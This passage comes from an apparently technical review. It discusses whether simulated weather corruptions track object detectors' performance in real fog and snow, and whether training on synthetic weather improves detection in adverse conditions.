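Agnihotri and colleagues consider the average across corruptions a reliable proxy for comparing models, but warn that individual corruptions may not be. A correlation of 0.759 accounts for about 58% of the variation between models, and the 0.349 for fog accounts for about 12%. Simulated frost predicts performance in real fog better than simulated fog does, so a corruption's name is not a reliable guide to the real condition it represents. The correlations also use raw scores, without an adjustment like the one Taori and colleagues made for ImageNet, so some of the agreement may reflect ordinary accuracy.

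Even a high correlation does not indicate how large the loss will be. Snow has the best agreement in the table, but simulated snow seems to harm detection far more than real snow does. Lee, Hong and colleagues' Faster R-CNN falls from 42.2 on clean Cityscapes images to 2.2 in simulated snow, whereas the BDD100K detector of Michaelis and colleagues keeps 85% of its score in real snow. The scenes differ, but probably not enough to explain such a gap. Simulated snow may still be useful for ranking models while greatly overstating how much real snow lowers their scores.

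Nobody seems to have made a comparison this large for detection. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 61 detectors, but only on synthetic corruptions, and it compares these with real conditions only for segmentation.

There is more direct evidence that simulated weather is useful for training. Driving datasets contain little bad weather. *Time To Shine* (Rothmeier, 2024) reports that fog makes up 0.2% of BDD100K and rain 8.0%, and finds that fine-tuning detectors on synthetic fog, snow and rain improves them in adverse weather. In *Multi Weather City*, Musat (2021) generated bad-weather versions of Cityscapes and tested on real conditions from other datasets, with gains that often exceed ten points of AP. *A-BDD* (2024), however, says that existing weather augmentations often lack solid evidence of closing performance gaps in real scenes. The successful simulations also imitate the weather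 in which the detectors will work, so they are stronger evidence for preparing for known conditions than for generalisation to unseen ones.
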